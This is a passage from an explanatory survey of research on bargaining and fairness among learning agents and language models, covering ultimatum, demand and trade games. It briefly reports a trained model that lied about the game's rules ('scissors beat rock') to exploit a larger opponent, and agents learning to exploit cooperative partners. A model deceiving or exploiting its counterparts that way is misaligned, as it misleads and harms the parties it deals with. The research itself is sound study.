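Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners started with no information about bargaining, so all their habits came from playing the game. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and its training text includes a great deal about bargaining and probably about the ultimatum game too. Its offers reflect that text and its developers' later adjustments, so they are not evidence about learning through play, as in the earlier cases. To study that kind of learning, researchers have to let a model play many times and adjust it according to its own payoff.

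Most models that have not been trained to bargain offer about half of a fixed sum, whereas models trained on their own payoffs in division games have learned to claim everything they can. However, those division games do not allow refusals, so they pose a different problem from the ultimatum game.

### Dividing a fixed sum without training

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve openly available models play one-shot ultimatum games over 100 points, with each model in both roles. Seven models offered between 47 and 51 points on average, three offered 20 to 22, one offered 40 and one offered 60. Only the model that offered 40 came within five points of the human average. Size does not explain the differences, since the Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters all offered about half, while the one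 with 8 billion offered 22. For two of the twelve models, presenting the same rules in another form moved the average offer by nearly 50 points, although these comparisons rest on only two runs each.

Bin Tareaf tested what responders would accept by showing them a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Several refused low offers, as people do. He then changed the rules so that a responder received 40 points for refusing. A responder trying to maximize its points should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the twelve models did, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, which was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-14B raised its acceptance threshold from 25 to only 33, and Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, although refusing had become more profitable. Most of these models seem to refuse low offers largely regardless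 of how many points they lose by refusing. They are all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models.

A language model's acceptance threshold is easy to move. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as a responder, and it began to accept once offers exceeded about 30 out of 100. When they told it to be altruistic, it accepted offers of 10. When they showed it six worked examples, the threshold moved between roughly 10 and 40 depending on how many ended in acceptance. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise from the network's internal activity whether the model would accept. They could then set the threshold anywhere from 30 to 60 by pushing that activity in the direction the classifier had found. A responder with a threshold of 60 refuses an even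 split, which people hardly ever do. Fan and colleagues call the trait they adjusted altruism, but the experiment shows only that they could control acceptance. It doesn't show that they changed the model's concern for the other player, because a responder who cares only about money also accepts every positive offer.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) instructed six models to be greedy, fair or selfless and ran 2,700 games over $10. Two fair players always agreed, nearly always immediately and on equal shares. Two greedy players reached a deal in 93.7% of games. This rate is not directly comparable with the 84% of offers that people accept, because these games lasted up to five rounds, so a responder could refuse four times and still get another offer. Greedy and selfless players chose strategies that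 matched their instructions but ended up with less extreme shares than Yadav and colleagues expected, perhaps, they suspect, because training on human preferences has made the models more moderate. They also report that models came closer to human norms when asked to reason about their own and the other player's beliefs, but most effects of the reasoning method did not hold in a reanalysis that allowed for dependence between games.

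### Prices, chips and vetoes

A buyer and a seller usually do not know how much there is to divide. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller has a secret minimum. The difference between these two prices is the surplus, a fixed sum that the agreed price divides between the players. Neither player knows how large it is, and they have up to ten rounds to agree.

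Five models played 15,000 such negotiations against one another. OpenAI's o3 took 77% of the surplus as seller and 47% as buyer, and still closed more than 95% of the possible deals in both roles. As seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, took only 24% of the surplus and closed 86% of deals. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 divided the surplus almost evenly, while two copies of o3 gave the seller 68%. An extreme opening offer carries little risk for o3 because it can make a better one in the next round. A proposer in the ultimatum game has no next round, so o3's success does not imply that low offers would be profitable there.

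*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the best possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other language models accepted. Qian and colleagues also wrote Bayesian agents, which kept a probability for every valuation the other players might have and ruled out valuations that those players' answers contradicted. These agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they achieved 74–80% of the possible gain, the most of any group.

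None of these percentages is a share of a fixed sum, because the total depends on who trades what with whom. Each group also contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how a generous model would fare against people or Bayesian agents. Qian and colleagues expect that tougher opponents could exploit such a model.

Misjudging refusals can also prevent agreements that would benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to do the best for its own group. One of them put a plan to a vote, and a single no left every group with a fallback payoff. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, but proposers chose one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali told them how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would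 achieve. Voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and on the other 83 the representative whose group stood to lose voted no. That group did better by refusing, so the threat to refuse was credible, but the proposers mostly ignored it.

### Learning in small neural networks

Researchers trained smaller neural networks on conflicts of interest before they turned to language models. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave these networks a version of the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt had modelled. The agents compared earnings smoothed over recent moments, since two players in a long game rarely earn at the same instant. The dislike of inequality helped groups keep a shared river clean and harvest apples without exhausting the supply.

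In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents with no built-in dislike of inequality to negotiate who would join a team and how its members would divide the reward. The agents beat opponents with hand-written strategies and reached divisions close to those considered fair in cooperative game theory. By that standard, a member's share depends on how much they add to the teams they could join, so the split is even only when the players are equally useful.

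An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its environment, although the partner is learning too. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, in which an agent estimates how its own actions will change what its partner learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up always defecting, while LOLA agents learned tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. But LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models with billions of them.

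### Language models that learn together

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a less computationally demanding method to language models and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used three ten-round games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with neutral labels so that a model couldn't recall how to play it, and two games in which players divided items.

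In Trust-and-Split, the items are ten coins. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends the other a message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If q is the number of coins and a and b are the two claims, the player who claims a receives

q × a / max(q, a + b)

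If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what they claimed. If both players claim all ten, they get five each, and if one claims ten and the other five, they get 6.7 and 3.3. The other game, Split No-Comm, applies the same rule to hats, books and balls, but the players can't exchange messages, and both know how much each item is worth to each player.

This rule removes the central risk of the ultimatum game, which is that incompatible demands leave both players with nothing. Within a round, claiming more never reduces a player's own payoff. Suppose the player with the winning hand claims all ten coins. If the other player also claims ten, she gains five coins worth 5 to her, and her partner loses 50.

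Two players who always claim everything split the coins evenly and earn 55 together per round, or 27.5 each on average. If they let the player with the winning hand take all the coins, they earn 100 together, or 50 each on average, since both win equally often over time. If both valued the coins equally, always claiming everything would not reduce their earnings. The game therefore tests whether players can trust each other to take turns, because the best outcome gives one of them everything in each round.

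Piche and colleagues used a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model plays several games with the same hands. Training then raises the probability of the choices it made in games where it earned more than the average of the other games, and lowers the probability of those it made where it earned less. Each player learns only from its own payoff, and its partner is a copy that is also learning.

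Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners also learned only from their own payoffs, yet most of their pairs settled on an even split. A likely reason is that their responders could leave a stingy proposer with nothing. In Trust-and-Split, a player can respond to a greedy partner only by claiming more too, and the partner still gets half the coins.

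### Taking the other player's learning into account

The cheaper method is Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much more it earned than the player would earn on average from the same position. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the player's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, t is the round, γ discounts older rounds and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket is positive if recent rounds went better than average for the player, and training then favours actions that help the partner. If recent rounds went badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner.

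Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and giving up the coins has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and 5 for the partner, the same ratio as in the example with 5 and 50. If the only previous round had an advantage of 1 for the player, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.9, or 3.55, so training reinforces the gift. If that round had an advantage of −1 instead, the result is −4.55 and training discourages the gift, as ordinary training would in both cases.

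These players are not quite self-interested in the sense of the earlier cases, because their training uses the partner's payoff as well as their own. But the method uses the partner's payoff as a means of getting the partner to cooperate. It assumes that the partner will do more of whatever raises its own payoff, so rewarding cooperation should bring more of it. Once trained, a player no longer needs to see the partner's payoffs.

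Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in this way and paired it with other players. The cooperative players in the table always favour whoever values an item more. Each entry gives average payoffs per round, in the same order as the players in the first column.

| Players | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5, 27.5 | 82.5, 82.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
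| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |

The new players do well with each other and lose little to greedy players. They also exploit partners who always cooperate, as expected of players trained to maximise their own payoff.

In two of the eight training runs of Trust-and-Split, the players still became greedy and earned about 27.5 out of a possible 50. Given the overall average, the other six runs must have averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, without adjusting the settings. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

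In an ultimatum game, a responder trained in this way might refuse low offers to teach the proposer to make better ones. It might also hold out for more than half. Piche and colleagues' games contain no refusals, so they test neither possibility, but the paper cites related work in which language models steered their opponents into outcomes the models could exploit.

### Opponents that never learn

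Piche and colleagues also trained a small model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. When the fixed opponent was a player trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner became cooperative because that opponent retaliated against greed. An ordinary self-interested learner can thus end up greedy or cooperative depending on the opponent it trains against.

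Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to trade against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The models first imitated negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then learned from rewards that included their share of the surplus. Imitation made them hold out for better prices. The 14-billion-parameter seller closed 97% of possible deals before training, 49% after imitation, and 99% after reinforcement learning. By then its share of the surplus in completed deals had fallen back to 40%, almost the same as before training.

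Bergemann and colleagues say that reinforcement learning eroded the gains from imitation, but this seems too harsh for the larger seller. After imitation, it took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range and closed 49% of deals, so it averaged at most 34% per negotiation, less than the untrained model's 38%. Reinforcement learning raised this average to about 40%. The smaller model did do worse as a buyer, with its share falling from 41% after imitation to 20%, and it closed no more deals than before.

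In negotiations where no price could suit both sides, the smaller model, playing the seller, agreed to a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation training and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which gave no points for the outcome whether a player walked away or accepted a loss. A learner with this reward has little reason to avoid a bad deal, and it earns more from any profitable deal than from no deal. The responder in the ultimatum game faces the same choice between a small gain and nothing when she considers a low offer.

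Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent so that the same behaviour would keep earning the same reward and two learners couldn't lead each other into a bad equilibrium. This makes training easier, but the results can't show which split a population would settle on. A learner facing a fixed opponent only has to find the best reply, as Zhong and colleagues' proposer did. Refusing a price may bring a better one later in the same negotiation, but it can't teach the opponent to open more generously next time. When a whole population learns together, the offers its members make determine which acceptance thresholds survive, and the surviving thresholds determine which offers are profitable.

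*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit, in that only the proposer learns. Its training games include an ultimatum game with several rounds. The method collects a batch of conversations, uses them to estimate the eventual payoff from each possible reply, and retrains the model to prefer replies with high estimates.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used newer models and a harder task. They trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 against fixed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The contracts covered seven to ten issues. Some issues were pure conflicts, but others mattered more to one side, so the total value was not fixed. The seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for failing to reach one.

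| Seller | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, untrained on the task | 0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained on the task | 0.515 |
| Gemma 4 12B, untrained on the task | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4 12B, trained | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained | 0.623 |

The trained sellers learned to start with ambitious demands, even though the penalty for failure made the worst contract better than no deal. The 31-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation, which untrained sellers seldom did. Those terms would have scored 0.757, and the final deals scored 0.135 less. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the openings caused the improvement, but o3 used a similar approach in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

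Some of what a seller learns can be specific to the buyers it trains against. One 2.3-billion-parameter seller, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved its average score, but most of the gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. Tabacof and Joglekar had only one buyer from each family, so they can't say whether the family or the individual model explains the gain. In either case, the seller's higher average partly reflects how particular buyers behave, and those buyers could not learn to refuse its demands.

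## Simultaneous demands by parties with different ideas of fairness

In the Nash demand game, devised by the mathematician John Nash, two players each demand a share of a sum without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, both players get what they demanded, and any remainder goes to nobody. If the demands add up to more, both players get nothing. Piche and colleagues' language models also claimed their coins simultaneously, but they still got something when their claims exceeded the total.

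The demand game is close to the ultimatum game in many of the models above, because the responder sets her threshold before she sees the offer, so both players choose at the same time, as they do in the demand game. The two games then differ only when the offer is higher than the threshold. If a responder would accept 10% and the proposer offers 40%, she gets 40% in the ultimatum game. In the demand game, she would get the 10% she asked for, and the other 30% would be lost.

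This difference affects which splits can last. A responder who receives high offers can lower her threshold without reducing her payoff, but a player in the demand game who asks for less immediately gets less.

Every pair of demands that adds up exactly to the whole is a Nash equilibrium, as is every matching offer and threshold in the ultimatum game. Subgame perfection removes none of these equilibria, because both players move at once. Careful reasoning doesn't pick one out either. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) imagine that Jack demands 90% because he expects Jill to ask for 10%, while Jill demands 75% because she expects Jack to ask for 25%. Both respond rationally to their expectations, and both get nothing. Yet Alexander and Skyrms report that people who play this game in the laboratory always split the sum equally unless something obvious distinguishes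 the two players.

### Three possible demands

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, reduces the game to demands of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Players from a single large population meet at random. Each entry below is the payoff to the player making the demand on the left.

| | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
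| Demand 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Demand 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands 1/2, everyone earns 1/2. A newcomer who demands 1/3 earns only 1/3, and one who demands 2/3 earns nothing. Both would do better by copying the others, so the population returns to the even split after a small disturbance. No other single demand is stable in this way. If everyone demands 1/3, a player can demand more and get it, and if everyone demands 2/3, a player who demands 1/3 is the only one who earns anything.

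A mixture of demands can be stable too. Suppose half the population demands 1/3 and the other half 2/3. The modest players always get 1/3. The greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player, which is half the time, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands 1/2 succeeds only against the modest half and averages 1/4. Nobody has a reason to copy her, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

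This population loses a third of what it could earn. In a quarter of meetings two greedy players get nothing, and in another quarter two modest players leave a third of the sum unclaimed. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less than modest players, so their numbers fall again.

Players demanding 1/2 can break up the mixture only if there are enough of them. A demand for 1/2 fails only against greedy players, so it earns more than 1/3 once greedy players make up less than a third of the population. To reach that point from the even mixture, one player in six would have to switch from demanding 2/3 to demanding 1/2 at about the same time.

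### How often populations reach an even split

Alexander and Skyrms modeled players dividing ten dimes. They started 100,000 populations from random mixtures of demands, and each population followed the replicator dynamics, one generation at a time.

| Demands in the final population | Number of runs | Part of the sum wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 0% |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 20% |
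| 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 40% |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 60% |
| 1 and 9 | 38 | 80% |

The last column follows because everyone in a stable mixture earns, on average, the lower of the two demands. When the demands are 4 and 6, for example, each player averages 4 dimes, so two players together average 8 of the 10.

Alexander and Skyrms found that the even split had the largest basin of attraction whether players divided quarters, dimes or pennies, with 57% to 63% of runs ending there. The next largest basin always belonged to the mixture closest to the even split, which is 49 and 51 when players divide a hundred pennies. Very unequal demands are therefore unlikely to survive, but a population that misses the even split by a dime still wastes a fifth of its money. The percentages also depend on treating every starting mixture as equally likely, and there is no particular reason to think real populations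 began that way.

### Meeting one's own kind

The even split does better if players tend to meet others who make the same demand. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, set out how Skyrms modelled this in earlier work. If a share p of the population makes some demand, a player making that demand meets another such player with probability

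p + e(1 − p)

where e measures how strongly like meets like. When e is zero, players meet at random, and when it is 1, they meet only their own kind.

In the mixture of 1/3 and 2/3, modest players earn 1/3 whatever e is. A newcomer who demands 1/2 now meets another such newcomer with probability e. Once the mixture has adjusted to the new pattern of meetings, she meets a modest player half the time. She therefore earns (1/2)(1/2 + e), which is more than 1/3 if e is above 1/6. This agrees with Skyrms's result that the mixture virtually disappears when e is 0.2 or more, and almost every population then ends at the even split.

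Neighbourhoods can produce such a pattern even when no one seeks out similar players. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, each playing the ten-dime game with the eight players around her. Each player then copied her most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than she had. More than 99.5% of the populations ended at the even split, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. All the exceptions had started with fewer than 17 players demanding 5.

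The grid differs from the earlier model in both the learning rule and who meets whom, so Alexander and Skyrms varied the two separately. They also tried a rule under which players copy any more successful neighbour, with a probability that rises with that neighbour's success. With fixed neighbours, 99.7% of populations reached the even split under either rule. When each player got eight new random neighbours every generation, 68% reached it under one rule and 70% under the other.

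The even split spreads because players at the edge of a patch of players who demand 5 copy neighbours who earn more. A player inside the patch earns 40 from her eight games, while a player who demands 4 earns at most 32. A player who demands 6 at the edge of the patch gets nothing from the three 5s she faces, so she earns at most 30, even if all her other neighbours demand 4. The 5s next to her earn 35, so she copies them.

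More extreme demands can spread briefly. A player who demands 9 and has five neighbours demanding 1 earns 45, more than anyone else nearby, so all her neighbours copy her. In the next generation these players mostly meet one another and earn nothing, and players who demand 5 soon regain more positions than they lost. Alexander and Skyrms do not analyse the grid completely, but *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* proves that a certain condition is sufficient for the grid to reach fair division.

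D'Arms and colleagues object that Skyrms's account depends heavily on the assumption that players tend to meet others who make the same demand. They built a model in which players can also tend to meet those who make different demands, and argue that this makes his conclusion less secure. They also doubt that a habit of demanding half amounts to a concept of justice. Skyrms later accepted part of the first objection. He notes that greedy players do very well if they mostly meet modest ones, and that a mixture of the two can persist if this pattern of meetings puts players who demand half at enough of a disadvantage.

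### Rare mistakes

Players who make random mistakes or experiment also move the population towards the even split, but very slowly, because the population leaves a stable state only when many players try another demand at once. According to Alexander and Skyrms, the economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that the share of time a population spends at the even split approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.

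Young's bargaining model has two groups, such as buyers and sellers. Each player looks at a sample of the other side's recent demands and makes the best reply to it. Suppose buyers customarily get 7 out of 10 and sellers 3, but some sellers mistakenly demand 4. A buyer who keeps demanding 7 gets nothing from those sellers, while a demand for 6 always succeeds, so he does better to demand 6 if more than one in seven of the sellers in his sample demanded 4. A seller would lose a third of her income by lowering her demand from 3 to 2, so she does it only if more than a third of the buyers in her sample demanded 8.

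The side with the larger share therefore gives way after fewer mistakes, which pushes unequal customs towards the middle. An even split is the hardest to dislodge, because either side gives way only if more than one in five of the sampled demands are too high. In a sample of 35, this takes about seven mistakes, compared with five at the 7–3 custom. If players make a mistake once in a thousand times, needing two more mistakes makes the even split roughly a million times less likely to be dislodged. A side that looks at larger samples gives way less easily and gets more than half in the long run.

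Alexander and Skyrms doubt that such a long run explains much. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of 4 and 6, about 3,333 players demand 6. Demanding 5 becomes worthwhile only when fewer than 2,000 players demand 6, so 1,334 of those players would have to try 5 simultaneously. If one player in a hundred experiments at a time, only about 33 of the 3,333 will be trying anything new.

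Gale and colleagues instead expected rare shocks to favour the minimal offer in the ultimatum game. The demand game differs because every mistake causes a loss, and the size of the loss depends on how much the player stood to gain.

### Who should give way?

In an undivided population, two players who meet cannot tell which of them should ask for 2/3 and which for 1/3. Demanding half is the only efficient custom that doesn't require them to know. If players differ visibly, they can use the difference to coordinate on an unequal split.

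Skyrms describes a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which every player has one of two tags, which have no meaning at first. Players remember how people with each tag have behaved and choose the demand that should get them the most. In one possible outcome, players with the same tag share equally, but when the tags differ, players with one tag always demand 2/3 and players with the other always accept 1/3. These shares add up to the whole, and a disadvantaged player who demanded half from the other group would get nothing. Axtell, Epstein and Young interpret this as the spontaneous emergence of social classes.

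O'Connor (2022) concludes in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that, in models of this kind, fairness is no longer the expected outcome once the population is divided into groups or social categories, and discriminatory norms often emerge. In Skyrms's models of an undivided population, however, costless signals that have no meaning at first greatly enlarge the basin of attraction of the even split, because players who share equally come to recognise one another for a while.

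Whether classes last also depends on how players learn. Skyrms found that in networks where players choose their partners, rational choice stabilises classes and imitation destabilises them. A likely reason is that a player who calculates the best reply settles for 1/3, since the alternative is nothing, while an imitator sees that the other class is richer and copies its demands.

The roles of proposer and responder distinguish players in a similar way, but they also settle who must concede, because only the responder can still change her mind once the offer is made. With simultaneous demands, each player can hope the other will concede, so they avoid conflict only if they already share a norm about who should get what. This fits the laboratory results, in which people split equally when they make simultaneous demands but offer about 40% when they move first.

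### Agents trained apart

Alexander and Skyrms treat an equal split as obviously fair because the two players are in the same position. When their positions differ, reasonable people can disagree about what is fair. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies what happens when people who disagree in this way train software agents separately and then have the agents bargain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, by the same four researchers and two others, develops the work and defines normative disagreement as a difference over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

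Their simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

As in the demand game, both players gain from any agreement and get nothing if they insist on different ones. But their payoffs total 5 at one concert and 4 at the other, so each player can defend their preferred concert on principle. A welfare function expresses such a principle as a formula for scoring outcomes, and different functions give different agreements the highest score.

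| Principle | What it maximises | Agreement | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The lower of the two payoffs | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product of the payoffs | Each half the time | 3, 1.5 |

All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the score. Impartiality rules out some demands. For example, if one agreement gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial function would score the second higher, even though player 2 would prefer it. But impartiality does not settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.

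Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play the concert game repeatedly with a method based on tit for tat. Each agent learns a cooperative way of playing, which maximises a chosen welfare function, and a way of punishing partners who depart from it. Some agents used the utilitarian function, and others used the sum of the payoffs minus a penalty for inequality, which recommends the same concert as the egalitarian function but is easier to train. These are the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

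| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained apart | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both averse to inequality, trained apart | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with different norms never attended the same concert. They could not respond to the disagreement, so each kept making its own impartial choice and both earned nothing.

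Agents can also disagree when no one has given them a principle. Stastny and colleagues trained other agents with LOLA, the method in which a learner takes its partner's learning into account. Depending on the run, pairs learned to always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky, or alternate. Agents that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated.

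The later paper adds two games in which players move around a grid collecting coins. In the original Coin Game, a player earns 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. The obvious way to cooperate is for each player to take only coins of their own colour, and agents trained separately typically did so.

In the modified game, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the first only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one player than to the other. Only the player whose colour matches the second coin can collect it. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest combined reward, but an inequality-averse agent also lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone. A utilitarian partner sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it.

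A utilitarian agent and an inequality-averse one scored 0.12 together, on a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two principles. They scored 0.92 when they swapped positions. Presumably each agent was then following the principle that favoured its partner, so neither took anything the other objected to. Two modest players in the demand game likewise never conflict. But in the concert game, two agents that each defer to the other still end up at different concerts.

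### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version, the agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner's behaviour doesn't match, the agent checks whether the partner is following another function on the list. If so, the agent draws again at random from the list. It punishes the partner only if no function on the list explains the behaviour.

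If both agents accept both principles and draw each with equal probability, they make only one unsuccessful draw on average before they agree. In the modified Coin Game, pairs with at least one adaptive agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. In the concert game, agreement failed only when the two lists had nothing in common.

However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. The working draft shows this with a procedure in which agents announce the principles they accept before they play. If their lists overlap, they both follow one shared principle, drawn at random. Otherwise, each follows its own default. The average payoffs in the concert game, with player 1's first, were as follows:

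| | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only the largest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both principles, player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 1.5. Player 1 can then raise its payoff to 4 by refusing equality, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only equality. If both do this, they get nothing. The problem has the same structure as the mixture of greedy and modest players. For either player, insisting on one principle earns more than accepting both as long as fewer than a third of its partners insist on the opposite principle.

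If the two sides came from separate populations of imitators, a balance at one third would not last. If one side insisted slightly more often, flexibility would spread on the other side, which would make insisting even safer. One population would end up always getting its preferred concert, much like the favoured class in Axtell, Epstein and Young's model.

Better training can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the utilitarian and egalitarian agreements are both equilibria, so neither player can gain by departing from either. If player 1 follows its utilitarian strategy against an egalitarian partner, it is departing from the egalitarian agreement, so it can't earn more than the 2 it would get there. Likewise, player 2 can't earn more than the 1 it would get under the utilitarian agreement. Agents that nobody can exploit therefore earn at most 2 and 1 when each insists on the principle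 that favours it, and in the experiment they earned nothing. Flexible agents can reach 3 and 1.5, but only if they risk being exploited.

The procedure also relies on both sides drawing from the overlap with equal probabilities. Player 1 would prefer to draw the utilitarian principle more often, so the players could disagree about the odds as they did about the concert. Stastny and colleagues recognise this. They also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but in a real negotiation a party could misstate its payoffs to make the agreement it prefers look like the fair one.

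### Making failure less harmful

Another approach is to leave the disagreement unresolved and try to reduce the damage when neither side gives way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that makes his decisions to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. This additional aim is called a surrogate goal.

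Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and the same loss to herself. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. A norm-adaptive agent avoids failures by conceding more often, whereas an agent with a surrogate goal should concede as often as before. Surrogate goals apply to threats of additional harm, so they would not recover the sum two players lose when they make incompatible demands.

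Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each containing one threat of each kind, both equally costly. They asked a model 20 times whether it would give in to each threat, then compared its response to the money-burning threat with its usual response to the ordinary one.

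Researchers tried four methods. The first explained the surrogate goal in the prompt, and the second trained the model on examples. The third split the task into steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added training for the rewriting step.

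Training on examples matched the usual responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money was about to burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models were old by the time the paper appeared; the researchers trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused the rewriting step so often that they had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

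Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats before testing anything else.

No agent in these experiments played Alice, so nobody chose between the two threats or learned from the responses. An actual threatener would have to believe that Bob's agent really cared about the burning money. Even then, if the agent responds identically to both threats, the threatener has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could give in slightly less often to the harmful threat, but Bob would then be more likely to suffer the harm if that threat were made anyway.
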